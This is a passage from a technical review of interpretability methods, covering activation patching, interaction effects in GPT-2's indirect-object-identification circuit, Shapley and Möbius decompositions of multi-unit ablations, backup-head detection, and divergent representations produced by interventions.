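| IOI, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the agreement task, the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1517 to the year 15" with a later year. Its corrupted prompts change only a single two-digit number, yet the rankings agree much less. The number of changed words is therefore a poor guide to how far the activations move.

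A rank correlation also gives a head with almost no effect as much weight as a name mover. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from changes in the order of heads that have little effect, so a correlation of 0.15 doesn't mean that the two methods pick almost unrelated sets of important heads. However, the IOI heads with the largest effects also change rank dramatically between the two methods.

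Using similar prompts reduces the interaction, but the measured effect then reflects only what differs between them. Swapping the names in an IOI prompt still leaves one name repeated, so heads that detect the repetition behave similarly in both prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that with this swap, none of the circuit's four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, ranks in the top 26 by NIE. When all the names are replaced and none is repeated, one of those heads ranks second.

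*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends narrow prompt changes for exploring a model and wide ones for confirming a circuit. It observes that narrow changes make restoring a unit a more sensitive test and corrupting it a less sensitive one. The curvature bound gives a reason to expect this, because the results of the two experiments should converge as the prompts become more similar.

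### Three patterns in the IOI circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 IOI prompts for their detailed study of GPT-2 small. Each corrupted prompt kept the sentence but replaced the names with new ones, none repeated. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks order the model's 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
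|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |
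| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |

For the name movers and most of their backups, restoring the head in a corrupted run has a much larger effect than corrupting it in a clean run. L9H6 is the second most helpful head in the model when restored in a corrupted run, but it looks like one of the most harmful in a clean run, where corrupting it *improves* the model's answers.

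The S-inhibition, induction and duplicate token heads show the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them alone does almost nothing, but corrupting it in a clean run harms performance a lot. If the clean sentence is about Mary and John, the corrupted one contains neither name, so a restored signal that a name has been repeated can't help later heads copy "Mary". A name mover's stored output, by contrast, already raises the score of "Mary".

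The two negative name movers lower the right answer's score in both experiments. Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat them as examples of a third pattern, in which the rest of the circuit partly opposes harmful heads. L10H7 fits, but the interaction for L11H10 is only about 2% of its PIE, so the evidence for this pattern comes mostly from one head.

Each measure misses a different part of the published 26-head circuit. All nine heads that detect the repeated name or support its detection rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, L5H5, does by PIE. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE and between 15th and 128th by NIE. These rankings use average effects, and for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the PIE varies between prompts by more than its average size. An average PIE near zero can therefore result from effects of opposite sign on different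 prompts.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the name movers' pattern "backup compensation", but a negative INT doesn't establish that another head would take over. Copy suppression could contribute to the negative value. A suppressing head can attend only to words in the prompt, so it may find "Mary" and lower that name's score in the clean run but not in the corrupted one. Their own results are also evidence against a simple reading of the label, since ablating the name movers hardly changed the effect of three of the four backups with the same pattern.

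### Compiled models have almost no interaction

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers whose correct circuits they already know, such as those generated by the compiler Tracr. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured INT in 129 Tracr programs from a public collection. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs they tested. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

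Tracr stores each of a program's variables in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it takes as input. Effects can interact only when an operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corrupted input changed, for example by comparing two counts. In most programs this never happens, so the effects of the component and its bypass are additive.

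Trained models have no such separation, so compiled models are poor tests of single-unit interventions. A method that ignores interactions can recover the circuit of a compiled program perfectly and still misrank GPT-2's attention heads. The perfect scores that Miller and colleagues reported for three search methods on a Tracr model are therefore weak evidence of how those methods perform on language models.

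### AND, OR and sums

An older explanation for why restoring and corrupting a unit can give different results uses logic gates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes a component C that receives input from A and B. If C needs both inputs, as in an AND gate, restoring A in a corrupted run does nothing because B is still corrupted, while corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them, as in an OR gate, restoring either one in a corrupted run recovers the behaviour, while corrupting either one in a clean run has no effect.

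The four runs express the same idea in numbers, with A as the unit and B as the bypass.

| Structure | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A plus B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three-variable example at x = 1 gives the same outputs as the OR row. At x = −1, still with x = 0 as the corrupted input, the same network gives −1 in the clean run and 0 in the other three. The output falls to −1 only if both h1 and the rest of the network receive x = −1, as in an AND gate. So the same unit can belong to an AND gate for one pair of inputs and an OR gate for another.

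Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the idea to sort the connections in a circuit. They search for the circuit once by corrupting connections and once by restoring them. They classify connections found only by corrupting as AND, those found only by restoring as OR, and those found both ways as sums.

The corrupting search usually misses part of every OR. Suppose it corrupts A first. The behaviour doesn't change, so the search leaves A corrupted. When it then corrupts B, the behaviour breaks, so it keeps B in the circuit and drops A. Had it started with B, it would have kept A. This helps explain why repeated searches return different circuits. Combining both directions made the results more consistent over 30 searches with different random seeds. For a search that tests connections one by one, it reduced the average difference between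 pairs of 1,000-connection IOI circuits by about 22 connections.

The sorting gave sensible results on the IOI task. AND connections typically came from heads with different functions, while OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same function. But the categories depend on where each search stops. If one search returns a much larger circuit than the other, some ordinary sums are mislabelled as AND or OR, so Chen and colleagues make both circuits the same size. The proportions of the three types also varied with the search method, so they don't reflect the model alone.

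Few interactions in GPT-2 are all or nothing. S-inhibition head L8H10 has a PIE of 0.254 and an INT of 0.706, so it works partly alone and partly with others. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also point out that a positive INT can mean different things. INT is positive for L5H5, which becomes helpful when the other units receive the clean prompt, and for L10H7, which becomes less harmful. A researcher has to read INT together with PIE to tell these cases apart.

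A large PIE doesn't show that a unit produced the effect alone. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's activation restores the answer, because that activation already includes the information the head copied. Similarly, the stored output of L9H9 depends on earlier heads that determined which name to copy, so its PIE of 2.575 measures an effect that the whole chain produced.

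### Should researchers remove the interaction or report it?

NIE mixes a unit's effect with the state of everything around it, so it makes sense to want to remove INT. But ranking by PIE to remove it loses most of the heads that detect the repeated name, and using prompts that are close to each other can hide the same kind of head.

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither works without the other, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero. The drug's entire effect comes from the interaction, and an analysis that removed it would find no effect.

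Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should report INT as a finding. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele's *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (2015), which notes that statisticians often treat mediated interaction as a nuisance although it can be medically informative. A researcher who already has the clean and corrupted runs needs one mixed run per unit and prompt pair to compute NIE, and only one more to compute INT.

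Some evidence suggests that interaction terms help researchers judge when simple explanations will fail. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) deleted directions from the weights of small transformers and compared the results with a model in which the units' contributions simply add. Across 39 sets of deletions, larger interactions went with worse predictions from the additive model, with a rank correlation of −0.83. But the measure gave no clear cut-off, because a threshold that separated good from bad predictions in the first 14 sets failed in the other 25.

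Khemais also shows that patching and ablation can disagree even when units don't interact. Suppose a decision depends on whether the sum of two units is positive, and each unit is 2 on one input and −1 on the other. On the second input the sum is −2. Patching either unit with its value from the first input raises the sum to 1 and flips the decision. Setting the unit to zero raises the sum only to −1, which doesn't flip it. The units' contributions add exactly, so INT is zero for the sum. The results differ because patching changes a unit by the difference between its two values, while zero ablation changes it by its distance from zero. Researchers should therefore calculate INT from the four runs rather than infer it from a disagreement between other experiments.

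Whether two units interact also depends on how the output is measured. In Geiger and colleagues' small network, h1 and h2 interact when the output is the true-or-false verdict, but not when it is the score used to reach that verdict. A report of an interaction is therefore incomplete unless it gives the output measure and the pair of inputs, just as an ablation score is incomplete without the replacement value.

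There is a stronger case for reporting INT than for using it to infer a unit's function. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could match the patterns to functions such as name moving because earlier researchers had already identified those functions, partly by ablating groups of heads. They acknowledge that INT would be harder to interpret in a model whose functions are spread over many units. INT also combines a unit's dependence on all the others into one number. The −2.281 for L9H9 is strong evidence that the head's effect depends on the rest of GPT-2, but it doesn't show which units are responsible.

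## Can removing several units together recover what single removals miss?

Researchers can remove units in combination to find out which other units an effect depends on. In the three-variable example at x = 1, removing h1 alone leaves the output at 1 because h2 rises to replace it, and removing h2 alone also leaves it at 1 because h2 was already 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0. A search that removes one unit at a time would therefore score both units at zero, although the output depends entirely on the pair. Testing other positive inputs wouldn't help, since removing one unit always leaves the other in place.

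### Splitting a joint effect into parts

Let v(A) be the cost of removing a set of units A, meaning the intact output minus the output without those units. The interaction between two units is the cost of removing both, minus the costs of removing each one separately:

I(1,2) = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2)

For h1 and h2 this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so their joint effect consists entirely of interaction.

Pairs are not always enough. Suppose three units each equal 1 and the output is the largest of them. Removing any one or two costs nothing, but removing all three costs 1. Every pair term is then zero, and the loss appears only in the term for all three:

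I(1,2,3) = v(1,2,3) − v(1,2) − v(1,3) − v(2,3) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3)

The Möbius transform, a standard tool in combinatorics, extends the pattern to a set T of any size:

I(T) = sum over all subsets A of T of (−1)^(|T| − |A|) × v(A)

Here |A| is the number of units in A, and removing no units has zero effect. The sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of a group equals the effect of removing the whole group.

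Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured such terms in GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the model's preference for later years by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. The two MLPs' functions partly overlap, so each matters more when the other is missing. The pair term was similar, at 0.194, when they inserted values from matched prompts instead of averages.

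The pair term is negative when one unit works through another, because removing the second unit does less damage once the first is gone. In the IOI circuit, all 36 pair terms between the S-inhibition heads and the earlier heads that supply them with information are negative. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar overlap for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. In four models, the damage from removing five induction heads plus the damage from removing the rest of their group was well over the damage from removing the whole group.

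A positive pair term doesn't always mean that one unit can replace the other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a term of +0.63 for S-inhibition head L8H6 and negative name mover L10H7, the largest of any pair they tested that included an S-inhibition head. But the two heads do different jobs. The term is positive because L10H7 lowers the correct name's score, and ablating L8H6 halves that reduction.

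A large joint effect does not always require interaction between units. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models on questions about pictures that conflict with what the models have learned to expect. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed many answers, and for 85.5% of those answers, removing any one head alone was not enough to change them. Single removals still moved the scores in the same direction, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. If the answer changes only when the score crosses a threshold, 21 small contributions that add up could produce this result. Removing the heads together would then show that the effect is spread across them, but not that any head compensates for another. In PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect, the corresponding share of answers was only 35.3%.

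### Dividing the effect between the units

The Möbius transform gives a number for every combination of units, which is too many to read. The Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members, reduces these to one number per unit. A unit's Shapley value is the further drop in performance when that unit is removed, averaged over every possible order of removing all the units one at a time.

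In the three-variable example, h1 and h2 can be removed in either order. Removing the first unit has an effect of 0, and removing the second has an effect of 1. Averaged over both orders, each unit's effect is one half, which is its Shapley value. Dividing each interaction term equally among the units involved gives the same answer, because each unit gets half of the pair term of 1. Shapley values always add up to the effect of removing all the units, while single-removal scores don't always do so.

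Two units can have equal Shapley values even when only one of them produces the output. In the intact run, h1 supplies the whole output and h2 is inactive. In another network, two active units might both equal 1, with the output equal to the larger of them. Each removal, whether of one unit or both, changes the output by the same amount in both networks, so the Shapley values are the same. These values measure how much the output depends on each unit across all combinations of removals, but they don't show which unit produced the output in a particular run.

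The other difficulty is the number of combinations. A set of n units has 2^n subsets, so GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10^43. Testing only pairs would take 10,296 joint removals but would miss cases like the three interchangeable units above.

Researchers can sample combinations of units to remove. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that removing one head at a time made no significant difference on most samples. It therefore estimates the heads' contributions from runs with 75% of them removed. With more than half of the heads removed, a smaller selection of heads was enough to reproduce the model's behaviour equally well.

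### Lesions in a network that plays *Space Invaders*

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single and multiple lesions in a network small enough to examine thoroughly. It had 19 neurons and 51 connections, and an evolutionary algorithm had produced its wiring and weights. The network played *Space Invaders*, one of the games Jonas and Kording had run on their simulated chip, and scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play.

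They first silenced each neuron and cut each connection separately. Silencing either of two input neurons did more damage than silencing any other neuron, while silencing neuron 0, an output neuron, made almost no difference. The most damaging connection to cut was neuron 0's connection to itself. These results seemed contradictory, because silencing neuron 0 also disables that connection, along with the neuron's ten others.

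Neuron 0 stands for "take no action". An input neuron numbered −4 excites it and its connection to itself inhibits it, so in the intact network it stays silent and the network keeps moving and firing in the game. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 grows more active until the network stops acting. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 as well keeps neuron 0 from becoming active enough to stop the game, and play continues normally. Neuroscientists call such recovery the Sprague effect, after experiments on cats in which a second brain lesion restored behaviour that the first had disrupted.

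The Möbius and Shapley calculations show how the two connections depend on each other. Let D be the damage from cutting the self-connection. Cutting the input from neuron −4 does about 0 damage, and so does cutting both, so the Möbius term for the pair is about 0 − D − 0 = −D. Considering only these two connections, the self-connection has a Shapley value of about D/2, because cutting it does D damage if it is cut first and about none if it is cut second. The input has a value of about −D/2, because cutting it has almost no effect if it is cut first but undoes the damage if it is cut second.

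Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values for the whole network by sampling random orders of removal. The self-connection had a high positive value, and the input from neuron −4 had a clearly negative one, although that input had seemed unimportant when cut alone. Silencing either neuron 4 or neuron −5 alone had raised the score, which suggested that both harmed performance, but according to the Shapley values the harmful neuron was −4.

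The analysis of combined removals also ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron, which Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute to its self-connection. This explains the connection's importance better than the neuron's, because silencing neuron 0 prevents its overactivity. Silencing it alone also barely reduces the network's performance, so its high value must come from combinations in which other neurons are missing too.

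The single lesions that did the most damage to the score also tended to change the correlations between neurons' activities the most, but neither ranking of the neurons agreed with their Shapley values. Agreement between two measurements is therefore weak evidence of a unit's importance if both come from removing one unit at a time.

Fakhar and Hilgetag call the single-lesion results biased, which assumes that Shapley values are the right standard. Silencing neuron 0 alone does hardly affect this network's score, but that doesn't mean neuron 0 is irrelevant to how the network plays. A Shapley value has the opposite weakness, since it averages over many heavily damaged networks that a researcher may not care about. It also doesn't explain how the units interact, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the neurons' activity to discover why the second cut restored play.

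Recording activity alone would not have been enough either, because neuron 0 is silent in the intact network. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) later lesioned several units at a time in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*. They found that a unit's recorded activity is not generally a reliable guide to its contribution, because the rest of the network transforms that activity before it affects the outcome.

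### Finding backups after a known failure

Researchers don't need to test every combination if they already know which units do a job and only want to find which others take over when those are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) remove the known units, then look for others whose removal now does more harm than it did before.

They begin with a proof that some backups are undetectable by the usual single-unit measurements. In a simplified version, q is 1 while the known units are in place and 0 after their removal. Two other units, b and n, both have an activation of 1, and the output is

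y = q + (1 − q) × b

The unit n doesn't appear in the equation, so it never affects the output. In the intact network q is 1, so y is 1 whatever the value of b. Removing or slightly changing either b or n therefore has no effect on the output. Any score based on a unit's activation, the slope of the output and the effect of removing that unit alone must therefore be the same for b and n. After the known units are removed, q is 0 and y equals b, while n still has no effect.

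Their method, called CoAx, gives each candidate unit u the score

growth = E(effect of removing u after the known units) − E(effect of removing u from the intact network)

The effect is the change in the logits of all possible next tokens. E measures its size as the variance of those changes, weighted by each token's probability in the intact run and averaged over prompts. An equal change to every logit counts as zero because it leaves the probabilities the same. Taking the difference ensures that a unit that was already important scores highly only if it has become more important.

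If the known units are three name movers, seven interactions can change a candidate's effect: one with each name mover, one with each pair and one with all three. Gong and colleagues prove that removing the name movers changes the candidate's effect by exactly the sum of these interactions. Two runs per candidate give the sum without measuring each interaction separately. But interactions of opposite sign can cancel, so a small change doesn't prove that there are none.

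The CoAx experiment used the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already identified three name mover heads and eight backups. The intact model scored the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one.

| Heads set to zero | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
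| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing both groups together lowered it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the losses from removing the units one at a time. If we treat each group as one unit, the interaction between them is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint loss. For random sets of the same size, the losses were roughly additive.

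The eight backups account for only part of the compensation. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the backups' direct contribution to the margin rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose by slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. Even with all 11 name movers and backups removed, about half of the original margin remained.

CoAx ranked the eight backups well above most other heads. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't one, was 0.941. Random ranking would give 0.5. Ranking heads by the damage from removing them singly gave 0.603, and the best of the established methods for estimating heads' importance in the intact network gave 0.665. Measuring the candidates only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so much of the improvement comes from comparing results with and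 without the name movers. Still, only four of CoAx's top eight heads were on the list of backups.

Gong and colleagues tested whether any equally severe damage would have exposed the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the margin and in how much their removal changed the model's output. Using these sets instead of the name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to about 0.40, which is good evidence that the ranking depends on which heads are removed and not merely on how badly their removal disturbs the model. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either, since freezing its scale raised the ROC-AUC to 0.983.

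The proof covers only three kinds of measurement, so the success of CoAx doesn't show that backups are undetectable in an intact network. The backups' activity tended to correlate more closely with the name movers' activity than other heads' activity did. Ranking heads by this correlation gave 0.93, although only three of the top eight were on the list of backups. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name from the final position gave 0.96. Neither ranking requires ablation, but the second works only if the researcher already knows what name movers do.

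The evidence is also weaker for other kinds of heads. In 12 tests, Gong and colleagues measured how much each head compensated by removing a group of other heads, then freezing that head so that it couldn't respond. The rank correlation between this measure and the CoAx score was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12. CoAx also depends on a correct initial list of heads. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.74, although starting with only one of the name movers still gave 0.94.

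### Removing more heads can do less damage

Removing more units leaves fewer that could act as backups, but it doesn't necessarily do more damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, using values from prompts with different names, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads in the same way, it fell by only 3.68. Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompts, so the result was not an effect of averaging.

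Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44. The interaction between the circuit and the rest is therefore

3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 = −2.51

or −2.52 before rounding. While the circuit is intact, the other heads help the model choose the right name. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong one, and ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

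This complicates the usual test of a circuit, which removes everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives. The loss of 1.44 measures what the outside heads contribute while the circuit is working. Subtracting it from the 3.68 lost when the circuit and the outside heads are all ablated gives 2.24, less than half of the 4.75 lost when the circuit alone is ablated. The subtraction gives a smaller number because it measures the circuit's effect when the other heads are already ablated.

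Large removals are also harder to compare with a control. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* removed a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B, which destroyed 97.1% of the ability under test. Removing 443 of the other heads destroyed only 2.9%. But the group contained more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so no control without heads from the group could match its distribution across layers. The closest match shared 222 heads with the group, and removing it destroyed 90.5%. Because of that overlap, the comparison can't separate the effect of removing those particular heads from the effect of removing so many heads in those layers.

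### Which heads are the backups?

According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues described their choice of eight backups as arbitrary, but Gong and colleagues treat those eight as reliable ground truth. Wang and colleagues had ablated the name movers, then listed the heads that were outside the other groups and now had a direct effect on the logit difference above a 2% threshold. Only four of the eight behaved much like name movers.

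Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much removing each backup lowers the logit difference, first in the intact model and then with the name movers ablated. Removing a backup should lower the logit difference more in the second case.

| Head | Similar to a name mover? | Effect in intact model | Effect without name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| L10H1 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
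| L9H0 | Yes | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| L10H6 | Yes | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| L9H7 | No | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| L11H9 | No | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
| L10H2 | No | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| L11H2 | No | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers hardly changed. L10H2 and L11H2 account for about four-fifths of the total increase, and L11H2 harmed the model's answers before the name movers were ablated.

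These results don't conflict with the joint losses Gong and colleagues measured, because a group can compensate even if some of its members don't. The two papers also agree about L10H6, the only backup Gong and colleagues examined individually. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers.

The disagreement is about L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0. ROC-AUC is the share of non-backup heads that each backup outranks, averaged over the eight backups. Even if the other five backups outranked every non-backup head, an ROC-AUC of 0.941 would require these three to outrank about 84% of the non-backup heads on average. CoAx must therefore have detected growth in at least some of the three that Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not see, unless most non-backup heads shrank in importance.

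Gong and colleagues set heads to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted outputs from matched prompts, but this difference is an unlikely explanation. CoAx found the backups at least as well with averages (0.974), values from other prompts (0.961) and random noise (0.963) as with zeros. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because the values from other prompts could come from any word in any of 96 IOI sentences, so they weren't the matched values that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used.

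The output measure probably matters more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only the difference between the two names' logits, whereas CoAx counts changes to every token's logit. Gong and colleagues found that less than 1% of each backup's effect, by their measure of size, lay in the direction that separates the two names. So a head could become much more important to the model's overall predictions without affecting which name gets the higher logit. For example, it might raise both names' logits by the same amount relative to those of all other tokens.

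Wang and colleagues originally measured direct effects instead. After the name movers are ablated, L10H10 might write more of the right name into the residual stream while a negative name mover in layer 11 subtracts more of it. L10H10's direct effect would then grow, but the total effect of removing it would stay the same.

The list may also leave out some backups. Gong and colleagues made a second list without removing any heads, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three from the original eight and two new ones, L11H1 and L11H6. When they removed the name movers, these five heads compensated more than similar heads in the same layers.

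A further experiment could show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. It would measure each head's direct effect, its total effect on the two names and its effect on all tokens, using the same runs and the same replacement values. Until then, the evidence that GPT-2 small compensates when its name movers are removed is much stronger than the evidence that L10H10, L10H1 or L9H0 is responsible.

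## Does the intervention put the network in a state it would never reach by itself?

In the three-variable example, h1 equals x on every real input. On a graph of h1 against x, the states that the network reaches by itself form a straight line. Setting h1 to 0 when x is 1 moves the network to the point (1, 0), which is not on that line. At that point h2 becomes active and compensates, which hides the effect of h1. No input can activate h2, so this compensation happens only when an experimenter intervenes.

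A different replacement value doesn't solve the problem. The unit h1 equals 0 when x = 0, but never when x = 1. At x = 1 its only natural value is 1, and setting it to 1 changes nothing. Woodward's conditions don't exclude the problem either, because they restrict which variables an intervention may change but allow any resulting combination of values.

A divergent representation is an internal state, produced by an intervention, that lies outside the range of states the network reaches on real inputs. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed that common interventions on language models produce such states, and examined when this undermines researchers' conclusions.

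### Swapping the value of one neuron

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the pairs of activations it produces on one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. With activations measured from the centre of the disc, one input gives the pair (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). If a researcher patches the first neuron's value from the first input into the run on the second, the pair becomes (r, r), which is r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre. The patched state is therefore outside the disc, even though each neuron has a value that it takes on a real input.

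Grant and colleagues also prove which shapes avoid this. If swaps never leave the set of natural states, the set must contain every combination of the values that the neurons take separately. To build any such combination, one can start with a natural state that has the desired value for neuron 1, patch in neuron 2's value from a natural state that has it, then neuron 3's, and so on. Each step stays in the set, so the final state is natural too. If the set is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, it must be a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes.

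Natural states fill such a box only if each neuron can take its full range of values regardless of the other neurons' values. This is unlikely in a densely connected layer, because its neurons all receive the same inputs.

The proof shows that some swap produces a state outside the set, but not that most do. For two points picked at random from the disc, swapping one coordinate gives a point outside it with probability 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9.5%. In the three-variable example, where the natural states form a slanted line, every swap between two different inputs gives a point off the line. The more closely a unit's activation follows the others, the more often patching that unit produces divergent states.

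Even when a unit's value stays within its usual range, the intervention may put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. Ahmad and colleagues call doses between −1 and +1 "on-manifold" because they keep the neuron's value between the values it takes on a true statement and on its false partner. But the rest of the network is still processing only one of the two statements, so the neuron's new value and the rest of the network's activity may never occur together naturally.

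### How far interventions move real models

Grant and colleagues measured the divergence that three methods produce. Mean-difference patching takes the difference between the average activations in two conditions and adds it to an activation. The second method replaces an activation with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, learns which directions to swap between two runs so that the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts.

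They applied the first two methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DAS to a Llama-based model with seven billion parameters. They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They caution that divergence alone doesn't make a method invalid.

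*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse autoencoder reconstructions with real activations using the Fréchet distance, another measure of the gap between two clouds. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the distance between reconstructions and real activations was 1.99, while two samples of real activations were 0.22 apart. In one with eight billion parameters, the distances were 6.91 and 2.60. Putting the reconstructions into the larger model also made its text predictions worse, though some of that loss may come from missing information rather than the unnatural state.

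Steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's residual stream, can change activations much more. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models prompts with worked examples shuffled so that they no longer demonstrated the task, and tested how far steering restored the right answer. When Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the median difference between the activations on shuffled and correct prompts. When Llama had to translate English into Spanish, it was 26 times as long. Steering achieved 54% of the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations at the steered layer and every later one in Qwen, and 82% in Llama.

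Steering vectors of natural size did very little. Copying the correct prompt's activation at that one layer produced less than 2% of the effect, perhaps because later layers still take information from the shuffled examples at other token positions. So the successful vectors did not work by recreating the model's state on a correct prompt. The ratios may not be typical, because Shih and colleagues chose these two settings for how well steering worked in them.

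### A pathway that only the intervention opens

An unnatural state can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues construct a small network to demonstrate this. One layer has four activations (a, b, c, d), and three ReLU units read them:

u1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The score is u1 + u2 + u3. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural states. Their averages are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class B state should change the answer to A.

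| State | (a, b, c, d) | u1 | u2 | u3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

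The answer changes to A for both B states. For the first one, the whole score comes from u3, which is inactive on all four natural states. Grant and colleagues use the term "hidden pathway" for a route that is inactive on natural states but influences the output after an intervention. A researcher who looked only at the answer would take the change as evidence of how the network recognises class A, but the network never uses u3 for that.

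The second B state is less troubling. After the addition it becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which never occurs naturally, but the three units then have the values 0.25, 0 and 0. They have the same values on the first natural A state, so everything after them runs as it would on a real input. An intervention can therefore produce a divergent state in one layer without producing one in the next.

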